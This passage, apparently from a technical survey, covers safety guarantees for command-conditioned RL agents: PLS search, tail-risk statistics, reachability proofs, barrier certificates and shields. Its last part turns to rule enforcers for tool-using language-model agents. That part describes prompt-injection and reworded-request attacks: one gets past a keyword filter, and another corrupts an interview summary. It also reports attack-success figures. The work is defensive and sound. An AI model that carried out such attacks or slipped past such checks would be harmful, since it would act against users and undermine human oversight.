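2. It draws up a finite list of candidate commands, each a pair (*R*, *G*), and starts from one that is known to be safe.
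3. It runs the agent on a command (for 20 episodes in the experiments) and records the average reward and cost.
4. It uses these measurements to estimate the reward and cost of every other candidate, with a margin of error for each.
5. It counts a candidate as safe only if even a pessimistic estimate of its cost is within the limit.
6. It first tries safe candidates whose results could reveal more safe candidates. When little uncertainty remains, it turns to the safe candidates that might earn the most reward.
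7. It keeps the last command for normal operation.

The estimates come from *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method that treats an unknown function as smooth and random. It assumes that similar commands have similar costs. For each command *z* it gives a best guess μ(*z*) and a standard deviation σ(*z*), which is small near commands that the agent has already tried and large elsewhere. The pessimistic estimate, or upper confidence bound, is

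$$u(z) = \mu(z) + \alpha_j\,\sigma(z), \qquad \alpha_j = \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{|\mathcal{Z}|\, j^2 \pi^2}{6\Delta}}$$

where |𝒵| is the number of candidates, *j* is the number of the trial, Δ is the permitted probability of failure and π is the ordinary 3.14159.

On the tenth trial, with 100 candidates and Δ = 0.05, the fraction is 100 × 100 × 9.87 / 0.3 ≈ 329,000. Its natural logarithm is about 12.7, and the square root of twice that is about 5.0, so the upper bound is the estimated cost plus about 5.0 standard deviations. If the limit is 20 and a command's estimated cost is 12, the agent may try the command when the standard deviation is 1 (an upper bound of about 17) but not when it is 2 (about 22).

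For a single command, about 1.6 standard deviations would give 95% confidence. The multiplier α is much larger because the bounds have to hold for all candidates in all trials at once. A normally distributed quantity strays from its mean by more than α standard deviations with a probability of at most exp(−α²/2). The formula for α makes this limit equal to 6Δ/(|𝒵|*j*²π²) for each candidate in trial *j*. The limits add up to 6Δ/(*j*²π²) over the candidates in a trial and, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, to exactly Δ over all trials. The multiplier grows slowly, from about 4.0 in the first trial to 5.9 in the hundredth.

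### What the theorems assume

Theorem 1 explains why it is reasonable to treat the cost as a smooth function of the command. Let **J**(*z*) be the average reward and cost that the agent obtains when given the command *z*. With *n* recorded episodes of *H* steps each,

$$\left\| \mathbf{J}(z) - z - \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathcal{F}(z) \right\|_\infty \le \varepsilon(z) + o_P\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

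The agent's miss, **J**(*z*) − *z*, thus consists of a random function 𝓕 drawn from a Gaussian process, which shrinks as the data grow, a bias of at most ε(*z*), which does not, and a remainder that is negligible when *n* is large. The double bars take whichever error is larger, the one for reward or the one for cost. The theorem has six numbered assumptions:

1. The environment is nearly deterministic, in a version of the earlier condition that tolerates small noise in the reward and cost.
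2. The data cover the commanded combination of reward and cost from the starting state.
3. The probability density of that combination never becomes infinite, whatever has happened so far in the episode.
4. The density changes little between neighbouring combinations.
5. The network can come close to the ideal return-conditioned policy.
6. The training problem is regular enough for the errors in the network's weights to become normally distributed as the data grow.

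The set-up also assumes that every episode begins in the same state, the recorded episodes are independent, rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the network receives the whole history of the episode as input. The policy that produced the data must have depended on past rewards and costs only through the states and actions.

The theorem is little help in predicting how large the miss will be, because its error terms grow with *H*². One part of the bias is *H*²√(*m*/2), where *m* measures how far the best network available falls short of the ideal policy. For this part to stay below one unit of cost in a 200-step episode, *m* would have to be no more than about one billionth. However, PLS doesn't depend on the miss being small, because it measures the actual costs.

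The safety guarantee is Theorem 2. If PLS uses the multiplier above and chooses every command from its safe set, then with a probability of at least 1 − Δ, *J_g* ≤ *b* holds for every command it ever tries. (A third theorem states that, with enough trials, PLS finds a command whose reward is close to that of the best safe command within its reach. Wachi and colleagues note that the best command need not amount to the best policy.)

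Theorem 2 needs a seventh assumption, that at least one starting command is known to be safe. It also relies on conditions built into the method. The list of candidates must be finite, the measurement noise must be independent and normally distributed, and the Gaussian process must be a correct model of how cost varies with the command. Finally, the cost must not change faster than a known rate *L* from one command to the next. The published rule admits a new candidate *z′* if some command *z* in the safe set satisfies

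$$u(z) + L \cdot d(z, z') \le b$$

where *d* is the distance between the two commands.

The experiments set *L* to 0, as some earlier work had done. Taken literally, this means the command never affects the cost, so the rule would admit every candidate as soon as one passed. The program presumably checks each candidate's own upper bound instead. That check is sound if the Gaussian process is correct, because the multiplier already covers all candidates, but there is no second safeguard if the Gaussian process is wrong.

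Nobody knows in advance how smooth the true cost function is. Wachi and colleagues chose the settings that determine its assumed smoothness beforehand and used the same ones for the cost in every task. If the true function jumps sharply between two commands, a margin of five estimated standard deviations may offer little protection. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a study of this family of search methods, warns that practical implementations typically rely on heuristics that invalidate the theoretical safety guarantees.

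Wachi and colleagues concede that accurate models are not always feasible and that "a small number of unsafe deployments may occur". They say that in their experiments the search was safe in most deployments and recovered quickly whenever a command broke the limit.

They consider the safe starting command a mild assumption, since an operator can choose low targets. For Ant-Circle, they started with a target return of 250 to 300 and a target cost of 0 to 5. But agents often miss low targets badly, and in Haroon and Fleming's eight navigation tasks no target cost kept the agent within budget. A lower target return might have helped, but testing that would have required running the agent, which is the risk PLS is meant to avoid.

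### Results on nine tasks

Wachi and colleagues tested PLS on nine simulated locomotion tasks, with five runs per task and a cost limit of 20. The Circle tasks reward movement along a circle that extends beyond the permitted area, the Run tasks reward running fast between two boundaries, and the Velocity tasks impose a speed limit. The table shows cost as a fraction of the limit, so a value above 1 means the agent exceeded the limit. Reward is scaled from 0 for the worst recorded episode to 1 for the best. Both agents use the same kind of transformer, but the plain agent receives the limit as its target cost and the highest recorded return as its target return.

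| Task | Cost, plain transformer | Cost, PLS | Reward, plain transformer | Reward, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Ant-Circle | **2.23** | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Car-Circle | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Drone-Run | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Drone-Circle | **1.12** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
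| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The plain transformer exceeded the limit on Ant-Circle and Drone-Circle, while PLS stayed within it on all nine tasks. The search also corrected excessive caution on Hopper, where the plain transformer used only 12% of the limit. PLS found a command that used 42% and earned considerably more reward. With a limit of 40, PLS again stayed within it on every task, while the plain transformer exceeded it on Ant-Run.

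Some of this advantage comes from PLS being able to try commands in the real environment and measure the results, whereas the plain transformer got a single command chosen by a rule of thumb. An engineer who carefully tested a few commands by hand might have closed much of the gap, though without any bound on the cost of the tests. The published costs are also averages over five runs. On Drone-Run the average was 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so individual runs may have come much closer to the limit or exceeded it.

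### Average cost and the worst episodes

Even if every assumption holds, Theorem 2 limits only the average cost. An average of 20 is compatible with a cost of 100 in one episode out of five and 0 in the rest. For costs that are never negative, Markov's inequality gives the general rule:

$$P(C \ge k\,b) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

With a limit of 20 on the average cost per episode, at most one episode in five can reach a cost of 100. In the Velocity tasks, which last up to 1,000 steps, the robot could break the speed limit at every step in one episode out of fifty and still count as safe. It would also count as safe if it broke the speed limit exactly 20 times in every episode.

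*SteinGate* (2026) raises the same objection, that an average lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. To measure how much this matters, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, calculated the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, known as the *conditional value at risk*. If 90 out of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the overall average is 10, but the average of the worst tenth is 100.

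In tests of five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Many of the agents also exceeded the budget on average. One algorithm averaged 19, which would pass the usual test, but its worst tenth averaged 139. In a separate task where a robot pushes an object, one agent's average cost was 20 overall and 204 in its worst tenth of episodes.

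Stricter constraints did not solve the problem in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, including two that targeted the worst episodes and one that gave the agent its remaining budget, much as a constrained decision transformer does. As the constraints tightened, the agents stopped achieving anything, and their worst episodes were still far over budget. The tasks with speed-limited robots were easier, and the method they adapted kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every run on three of four tasks.

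An agent may be able to control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. In one navigation task, only 7% of episodes were both. PLS was tested on nine tasks, four of which involve the same speed-limited robots. None of the nine is one of these navigation tasks, so PLS may have been tested on the easier kind of problem.

PLS could in principle model the average of the worst tenth of episodes instead of the overall average. But each trial has only 20 episodes, so that average would depend on two of them.

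Another way to limit single episodes is to redefine the cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose a cumulative limit that also bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Leaving aside discounting, the argument is short. Let *N* be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. An episode with any unsafe step has *N* ≥ 1, so

$$P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$$

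whenever the average number of unsafe steps is at most δ. To make sure that no more than one episode in 100 contains an unsafe step, an operator can set the limit on the average to 0.01. The converse doesn't hold, since a single bad episode may contain many unsafe steps, so this limit can be stricter than necessary. A limit of 20, by contrast, gives no useful bound on the probability of a violation.

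Low limits are hard to check by experiment. If one episode in 100 contains a violation, a 20-episode trial has an 82% chance of showing none. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. No number of violation-free trials can establish that, so it requires a proof that covers every case.

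Theorem 2 also covers only the cost function as written. A robot whose cost function counts only speeding can incur zero cost while walking into people. Haroon and Fleming point out that benchmarks supply the cost function, whereas in practice writing it is the difficult part. This is the same gap between a command and its purpose that undermined the third premise, although a separate limit at least lets the operator state one kind of harm explicitly.

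The guarantee also assumes the environment stays the same. PLS learns how cost depends on the command for one robot on one floor. If the robot carries a heavier load or the floor becomes slippery, the old measurements no longer apply, and the search has to start again from a command that is safe under the new conditions.

### Newer methods with limits set at run time

Several recent methods try to make the transformer itself obey the limit more closely. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single policy for many limits and adds an adjustable penalty to the supervised training for costs above the target. *CORMA* (2026) extends the idea to several limits at once. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs several candidate pairs of targets in parallel and uses learned estimates of future cost to enforce the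 user's limit. It analyzes reward and cost separately and notes that there may be no single command that achieves both aims. Costs are still difficult to estimate from recordings alone with all of these methods.

Haroon and Fleming apply their guarantee to the training data. Their program ranks recorded episodes by apparent safety, uses 200 yes-or-no judgments about whether an episode went over budget, and then either certifies a selection of episodes or certifies none. It has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes are over budget. The program certified selections for four of fifteen tasks. When they retrained the constrained decision transformer on these selections, all 36 runs stayed within budget on average, including those on two navigation tasks where the transformer had previously gone over by nearly 50%.

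An agent that imitates mostly safe episodes can still be unsafe. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, but the agent that imitated them averaged a cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Across all fifteen tasks, Haroon and Fleming estimate a 22.4% probability that an episode run by their imitating agents exceeds its budget, even though these agents met the budget on average in twelve of the tasks.

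Other methods choose among policies or actions while the agent runs. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one of these, CAPS, which switches between pretrained policies that trade off reward and cost differently. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses changing environments by turning the remaining cost budget into a limit on each action. For example, if 10 units remain for 100 steps, an even split would allow 0.1 per step. Applying such a limit requires knowing an action's cost before the agent takes it.

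*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the rest of the episode will cost if the agent takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 20 and the cost so far is 12. If the estimate is 6, the total is 18 and the action goes ahead. If the estimate is 9, the total is 21 and the cautious policy takes over. Under the paper's assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent meets its constraint in every training episode. The learned agent can ignore its command without breaking the limit, because a separate rule decides when the cautious policy takes over.

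## Verification of safe behaviour

The fifth premise is that an agent with the other four properties stays within safe limits. A guarantee on average cost doesn't establish this, because individual episodes can still be unsafe. An operator who can't accept even one unsafe episode needs a proof that covers every case.

### The statement to prove

A proof starts with a model of the agent's surroundings: a function *f* that gives the next state from the current state, the agent's action and a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Let *I* be the possible starting states, *C* the permitted commands, *E* the disturbances that the model allows and *A* the forbidden states. If the agent's policy is π, its states follow the rule

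$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ \pi(s_t, c_t),\ \epsilon_t\big)$$

and the agent is safe for *T* steps if

$$\forall s_0 \in I,\;\; \forall c_0 \in C,\;\; \forall \epsilon_0, \dots, \epsilon_{T-1} \in E,\;\; \forall t \le T: \quad s_t \notin A$$

In words, the agent never enters a forbidden state, whatever its starting state, whichever permitted command it receives and whatever disturbances occur.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a similar definition for neural controllers that take no commands, but also requires the system to reach a goal. Without that requirement, a car that always stayed parked would count as safe.

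Adding commands to *C* makes the statement harder to satisfy. Suppose that every episode in the toy environment starts in s0 and that s1 is forbidden. Two of the three commands the table lists for s0 lead to s1 ("1 point in two steps" and "2 points in one step"), so the statement is true only if *C* excludes both. A neural network also responds to commands absent from its training data, so either *C* must exclude those commands or the proof must cover the network's responses to them.

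In upside-down reinforcement learning, the command changes at every step, so a proof of safety has to track both the command and the state. Each negative reward raises the desired return, so a command that starts with a low desired return can end up with a high one. Restricting the commands operators can enter is therefore not enough to limit the returns the agent will pursue.

### Testing, statistical guarantees and proofs

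A test shows what happened in a finite number of trials. A statistical guarantee uses those trials to bound how often the agent will fail in future, assuming that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Verification covers every case in the model, including untested ones.

If the agent fails with probability *p* under some command, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.01, that chance first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the command fails in under 1% of cases.

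The MicroRTS agent accepts 192 combinations of commands, and testing each one separately with 299 trials takes 57,408 trials. This isn't quite enough, because if every combination failed exactly 1% of the time, nine or ten would probably still pass. To have 95% confidence in all 192 results together, a tester needs 822 trials for each combination, or about 158,000 in total. The strategist can also change the combination during a game. Allowing for a single change gives 36,864 ordered pairs, which would take about 11 million trials at 299 per pair.

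Drawing a random combination for each trial saves effort, but it can miss a combination that fails every time. After 299 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the *average* failure rate is below 1%. But each combination accounts for only 0.52% of the draws, so one of them could always fail while the average stays below 1%. There is a 21% chance that the test never issues any given combination.

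Safe behaviour under one command is not evidence of safe behaviour under another unless there is some reason to expect the agent to behave similarly under both. Wachi and colleagues could draw conclusions about untested commands only because they assumed that similar commands have similar costs.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show how much ordinary testing can miss. They used the pole-balancing task CartPole, where the reward fully covers the safety requirement because the agent earns points only until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. They selected six decision-tree policies with nearly perfect returns and tried to prove that each would stay safe for 200 steps. They couldn't prove it for any of them, and one proof covered only 27 steps.

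One of these policies failed, but only from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about one chance in 8,000 of catching this failure, and a 95% chance of catching it would have required about 25 million episodes. Many users could accept such a rare failure, but a company running a million episodes a day would see one roughly every eight days.

### Reachability analysis

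*Reachability analysis* computes all the states that a system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on, and checks whether any of them is forbidden. Suppose a vehicle receives a commanded speed *c* between 0 and 10 m/s. At each step it closes half the difference between its speed *v* and the command, and a disturbance ε changes the result by up to 1 m/s either way:

$$v_{t+1} = \tfrac12 v_t + \tfrac12 c_t + \epsilon_t$$

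If the vehicle starts at 10 m/s or less, its speed can be at most 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 m/s after one step, 11.5 m/s after two and 11.75 m/s after three. If speeds of 13 m/s or more are forbidden, the vehicle is safe for those three steps under every permitted command, even if the command keeps changing. The proof does not cover commands outside the permitted range. A command of 16 m/s can take the vehicle from 10 to 13 m/s in a single step, even without any disturbance.

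When a neural network controls a system, the set of states the system can reach quickly takes on a complicated shape. Verification programs therefore enclose this set in a simpler shape, such as a box, which also contains some states the system can't reach. If every state in the box is safe, the system is proven safe, but unsafe states in the box may be a false alarm, because the system may not be able to reach them. The overestimate tends to grow from step to step.

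Akinwande and colleagues compared six programs on 12 standard problems in which a neural network controls a simulated machine. In eight of the problems the stated requirement actually holds. Their own program, CLIPPER, proved six of these, and none of the others proved one that CLIPPER missed. The largest systems among the six have only six state variables. No program succeeded with a quadrotor that has 12 variables, over 50 steps. They also all failed on a docking spacecraft with just four, so the number of variables isn't the only obstacle. (Time advances in steps in this comparison, and results can differ in continuous time.)

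A program can make its boxes fit more tightly by cutting them into smaller pieces and analysing each one. Cutting the range of each variable into ten gives a million pieces for six variables and a trillion for twelve. If the system includes a desired return and a horizon, these two extra variables multiply the number of pieces by 100. Real programs cut more selectively, but the rapid growth remains a problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the forward analysis described here with a backward one to ease this problem.

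*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) mostly reviews tools that check only single decisions, for example that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. An agent can pass such a check at every step and still end up in an unsafe situation, because small errors can add up over a long episode.

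Decision transformers are even harder to verify. Marzari and colleagues describe transformers as an open problem for verification, partly because the attention mechanism violates the assumptions of many tools and the input is a history of varying length. They mention no verified command-conditioned agent of any kind in their survey, though one may exist.

Upside-down agents with small, ordinary networks look like better candidates for verification, but many verifiers require a network to be piecewise linear, or made of flat pieces joined at the edges. The gated and bilinear layers that make these agents more responsive to their commands multiply the command by the observation, so the network is no longer piecewise linear when both can vary. Fixing the command solves this if the rest of the network is piecewise linear, but the proof then covers only that command. Some newer verifiers, including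 CLIPPER, handle a wider range of nonlinear functions, so this obstacle may be temporary.

### Barrier certificates

The reachability argument above covers a fixed number of steps. A *barrier certificate* can prove safety for all time. It is a function *B* that gives each state a number, together with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η that satisfy these conditions:

- *B* is at most γ in every starting state.
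- *B* is at least η in every forbidden state.
- If *B* is at most δ now, it is still at most δ after the next step, whatever the disturbance.

The system starts at or below δ and can never rise above it, so it never reaches a forbidden state. For the vehicle, speed works as a certificate, with γ = 10, δ = 12 and η = 13. At 12 m/s, the highest possible next speed is 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 m/s, so the vehicle can never exceed 12 m/s.

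Certificates are hard to find for more complicated systems, so researchers now train neural networks to find them. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) build the certificate's conditions into the training loss, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold.

One calculation was enough for the vehicle because a higher speed, command or disturbance never leads to a lower next speed. Systems with this property are called *monotone*, and a program can check just the worst corners of a region instead of all of it. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to certify a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. Certifying the oscillator network took about 13 minutes. Of the two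 other methods tested on these networks, one failed to finish within 12 hours and the other ran out of memory.

Many systems aren't monotone. For example, the further right a pendulum starts, the further left it later swings. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can form part of a larger monotone one, so their approach may extend to other systems. However, the traffic and oscillator networks were already monotone. The method also requires that any state above an unsafe one is unsafe too. That suits traffic density, but not a robot that has to avoid a table in the middle of a room.

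A certificate applies to one system, one policy and one specification, as defined in *VeRecycle* (2025). An agent given a new command is in effect following a new policy, so its old certificate is no longer valid unless the proof treated the command as a variable, as the proof for the vehicle did. When a full proof requires too much computation, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, suggest checking the certificate while the system runs, and only for the states it could reach soon. This can warn of a violation or a faulty certificate, but it can't establish beforehand that the system is safe.

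### Proofs about decision trees

Decision trees suit reachability analysis because they already divide the states into boxes with one action each. König and colleagues begin with a box containing all the starting states. Their program splits this box along the tree's boundaries, moves each piece forward under its action, and repeats the process on the results.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks so that existing tools could verify the trees. Their proof for CartPole covered only the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second of simulated time. All six of König and colleagues' policies pass a ten-step check, including the one that fails from 12 in 100 million starting states.

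When a proof fails, König and colleagues use the failure to improve the policy. They trace the unsafe boxes back several steps, to a point where the agent may still be able to recover, and start half of the new training episodes there. On CartPole this raised the average length of the proofs from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. The same amount of training without these starting points raised it to at least 85.2. No run reached 200 steps, and in 40 of the 48 the program ran out of memory first.

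Results were better on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get over a hill. In 53 of 60 runs, the method produced a policy that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position, compared with 46 of 60 without the traced starting points. These proofs cover success at the task, not avoidance of harm, but the method handles both.

None of these trees takes a command. A natural next step would be to verify a single upside-down tree for CartPole, because every step before failure earns exactly one point and uses up one unit of the horizon. Given a command such as "200 points in 200 steps", the program could compute the running command at every step, and the proof should be little harder than it is now. Verifying a range of commands would require more boxes, and memory is already the limiting factor. The random forests that earlier researchers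 trained on this task would be even harder to verify.

### Commands in a formal language

A target return can't express "never enter the lava". *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can. It adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic, so the formula

$$\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{lava} \;\wedge\; \mathrm{F}\,\text{goal}$$

means that the agent never touches lava and eventually reaches the goal. Several recent agents take formulas like this as commands. *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to decision transformers. The agent in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) breaks a formula into subgoals and pursues them in turn, subject to safety constraints, and can take on formulas that it never saw in training. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) lets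 the agent consider future subgoals as well, and argues that formal languages are appealing where safety matters because they are unambiguous.

These agents learn to satisfy their formulas, but the evidence that they do so comes from experiments, so a clear command does not guarantee that the agent will obey it. The formula does give a verifier a precise statement to check. The verifier turns the formula into a small machine that tracks how much of it the agent has satisfied or violated, then analyses that machine together with the agent and its environment. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

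The number of possible commands also grows quickly. On a map with ten regions, there are 720 possible commands to visit three different regions in a given order, and more if a command can include a region to avoid. If the agent accepts any formula, the number of possible commands is infinite.

### Shields

Engineers can put a *shield* between the agent and its motors instead of verifying the agent. The shield checks each action and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state.

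Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 5 m/s², and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to drive on at the same speed or brake. If it drives on, it covers another metre before its next decision. At speed *v*, with a deceleration of *a* and a time τ between decisions, the distance it needs is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.1 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 11 \text{ m}$$

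The shield therefore overrides any command to drive on when the gap is smaller than 11 m. If the gap is at least 11 m and the vehicle drives on, at least 10 m remain, and the vehicle needs 10 m to stop. So if the vehicle starts at least 10 m from the obstacle, it never hits it. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so it would also hold for an agent that ignored its commands or acted at random.

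The proof depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. If the road is wet and the vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 13.5 m to stop. At a gap of 12 m, the shield still lets it drive on, although even braking at once would take 12.5 m. The shield applies the brakes at 10 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The shield and the agent both worked as designed, and the proof is correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows.

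An engineer who suspects that braking could be as weak as 4 m/s² can use that figure in the shield, though this means stopping earlier on dry roads. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises this idea. Its shields guarantee safety, to a chosen probability, for the worst case within a range of possible environments. The method can estimate this range from samples, but the result then holds only with high confidence, which makes it a statistical guarantee again rather than a proof. According to the paper, existing shields usually assume that the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment is known, an assumption "seldom met in practice".

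Other research makes the same trade-off. The shields in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) have strict safety guarantees throughout training, but only in environments with finitely many states and known safety behaviour. *RECREG* (2026) guarantees safety from the start of training when given the environment's exact transition probabilities. Without them, it must learn to estimate safety, and it guarantees only that the estimates eventually converge. According to Marzari and colleagues, shields of this kind have mostly worked in small, discrete environments.

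Shields can reduce unsafe behaviour during training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to cross a slippery grid next to lava. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents slipped in only a few times and reached a high reward early.

A shield also reduces the operator's control, since a command has no effect while the shield is overriding it. If the shield keeps stopping an upside-down agent, the horizon shrinks while the desired return stays the same, so the command becomes harder to meet and may go beyond anything in the agent's data. The agent will probably miss its target, but it won't hit the obstacle as long as the shield's model is right.

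### Enforced rules for language-model agents

Similar protection is possible for agents that act by calling software tools, such as programs that send email or pay bills. Separate software can inspect each tool call and refuse those that break a rule. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules about whole sequences of calls. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes rules for that task, which ordinary code then enforces.

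If the request is "Pay my Acme invoice", the rules require the agent to read the list of invoices before it pays anything, to pay only Acme, and to pay an amount that appeared in the list. A simple list of permitted tools could not enforce these limits, since it would have to allow the payment tool for any recipient and amount. The model that writes the rules doesn't see emails or web pages, so an attacker can't use them to influence it. The exception is a request that delegates part of the task, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". The rules then allow the agent only to fetch the list at first, and the model writes further rules based on what the list contains.

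*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, by Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), describes CUGA, a system at IBM that intervenes at five points, from the user's request to the final answer. Only some of these interventions are hard limits, as the table shows.

| System | Check | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sapien | which tools the agent calls, in what order and with which fixed values | code |
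| Sapien | whether a value matches something the agent has read | code, written by a language model for the task |
| Sapien | whether an email faithfully summarises a document | a language model |
| CUGA | blocking a request that contains certain keywords | code |
| CUGA | blocking a request that resembles a forbidden one | a similarity score, and a language model if several rules match |
| CUGA | step-by-step instructions and warnings about tools | the agent itself, which has to follow them |
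| CUGA | pausing before the agent uses a sensitive tool | code detects the tool and a person approves it, unless approval is automatic |

In a demonstration, CUGA blocked the request "delete every contact in CRM" (software for keeping customer records) before it reached the agent. The researchers then simulated a reworded request that got past this check. The agent wrote code to delete a database, and the system paused for a person's approval before running it. Checking actions as well as words helps because an attacker can phrase a request in many ways, but the agent still has to call the tool to carry it out.

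Shlomov and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent completed, not how much harm the system prevented. On 26 office tasks, the policies raised the success rate of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 49.2% to 82.3%. In a follow-up experiment, some of the gain came from warning the agent about unreliable services, which has little to do with safety. The agent also learned to decline questions outside its remit, which is more relevant.

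Tiffany and colleagues tested security directly. They assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely and can fool every check that relies on a language model, then asked whether Sapien's rules still allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote the rules, while a list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. Attacks were harder to rule out on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, because they misuse tools that the task itself needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks there, and the list of tools ruled out 32.4%.

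These figures don't prove that the remaining attacks are the only ones. The researchers chose the attackers' goals for Toolathlon themselves. When simpler checks didn't settle a case, they had another model search for an attack that the rules allowed, then judged the unresolved cases by hand. But the test is much stricter than the usual one, which plants malicious instructions and counts how often the agent follows them.

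Most of the successful attacks depended on the meaning of a text. For example, an agent that summarises job interviews must be able to write to the summary file, so no rule about tools and file names can stop an attacker from making it change a rejection into a strong recommendation. Other failures came from faulty rules. In one, the model misnamed a parameter when it wrote a rule, which left the real parameter unrestricted. The code enforced the rule as written, much as the vehicle's shield enforced a stopping distance for brakes the vehicle didn't have.

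Agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without any rules. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the rules took time.

### How far verification can reach

The case for optimism about general-purpose agents is that engineers may not need to verify the agent itself. A shield or a rule enforcer is far smaller than a large language model, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works. A more capable or hijacked agent still has to use the same tools, and the same actions are still blocked. Language models can also write the rules for each task, as Sapien shows, and should get better at it. Where engineers do need to verify a learned controller, a neural network can search for the certificate, which then only needs to be checked. The jump to systems with thousands of variables shows that the right structure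 can overcome limits that looked fundamental. König and colleagues argue that proofs are worth the effort where failures are dangerous, because statistical guarantees are not good enough there.

Sceptics answer that deciding what to prove is the hard part. Wang and colleagues argue that users can't specify every permission in advance, because new subgoals emerge as an agent works, and that many decisions depend on meaning, which fixed rules can't capture. Handing those decisions to another language model is circular, since the same kinds of attack may work on it. They cite one attempt to have a model write rules automatically, in which the model produced only about 71% of the rules needed. None of the 21 deployed systems they surveyed relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe, and 15 ask the user to approve individual actions. They acknowledge that this works badly too,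 because people who face dozens of requests tend to approve them without reading.

Current commercial deployments are weak evidence of what is possible. Sapien also answers part of the objection about circularity, because its rule-writer normally works from the user's request and never sees the attacker's text. But its results support the sceptics' objection about meaning, because more than 80% of the successful attacks on both sets of tasks depended on meaning. Better rule-writing would not stop those attacks, because the code cannot check whether a summary is honest.

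The two sides are partly discussing different claims. "The agent never pays anyone who isn't on the invoice list" is a claim about tool calls, and software can enforce it today for any agent, provided that the payment tool works as documented and the agent has no other way to pay. Verifying that "the agent never harms anyone" would require a model of everyone the agent might affect and a definition of harm. None of the methods described here supplies either, and faster verifiers wouldn't supply them.

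Between these extremes, much depends on the agent's tools. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount is easy to restrict, but a tool that runs any Python program is not, because the enforcer would have to work out what the program does. In their Toolathlon tests, they turned off the Python tool and required explicit limits on which terminal commands the agent could run.
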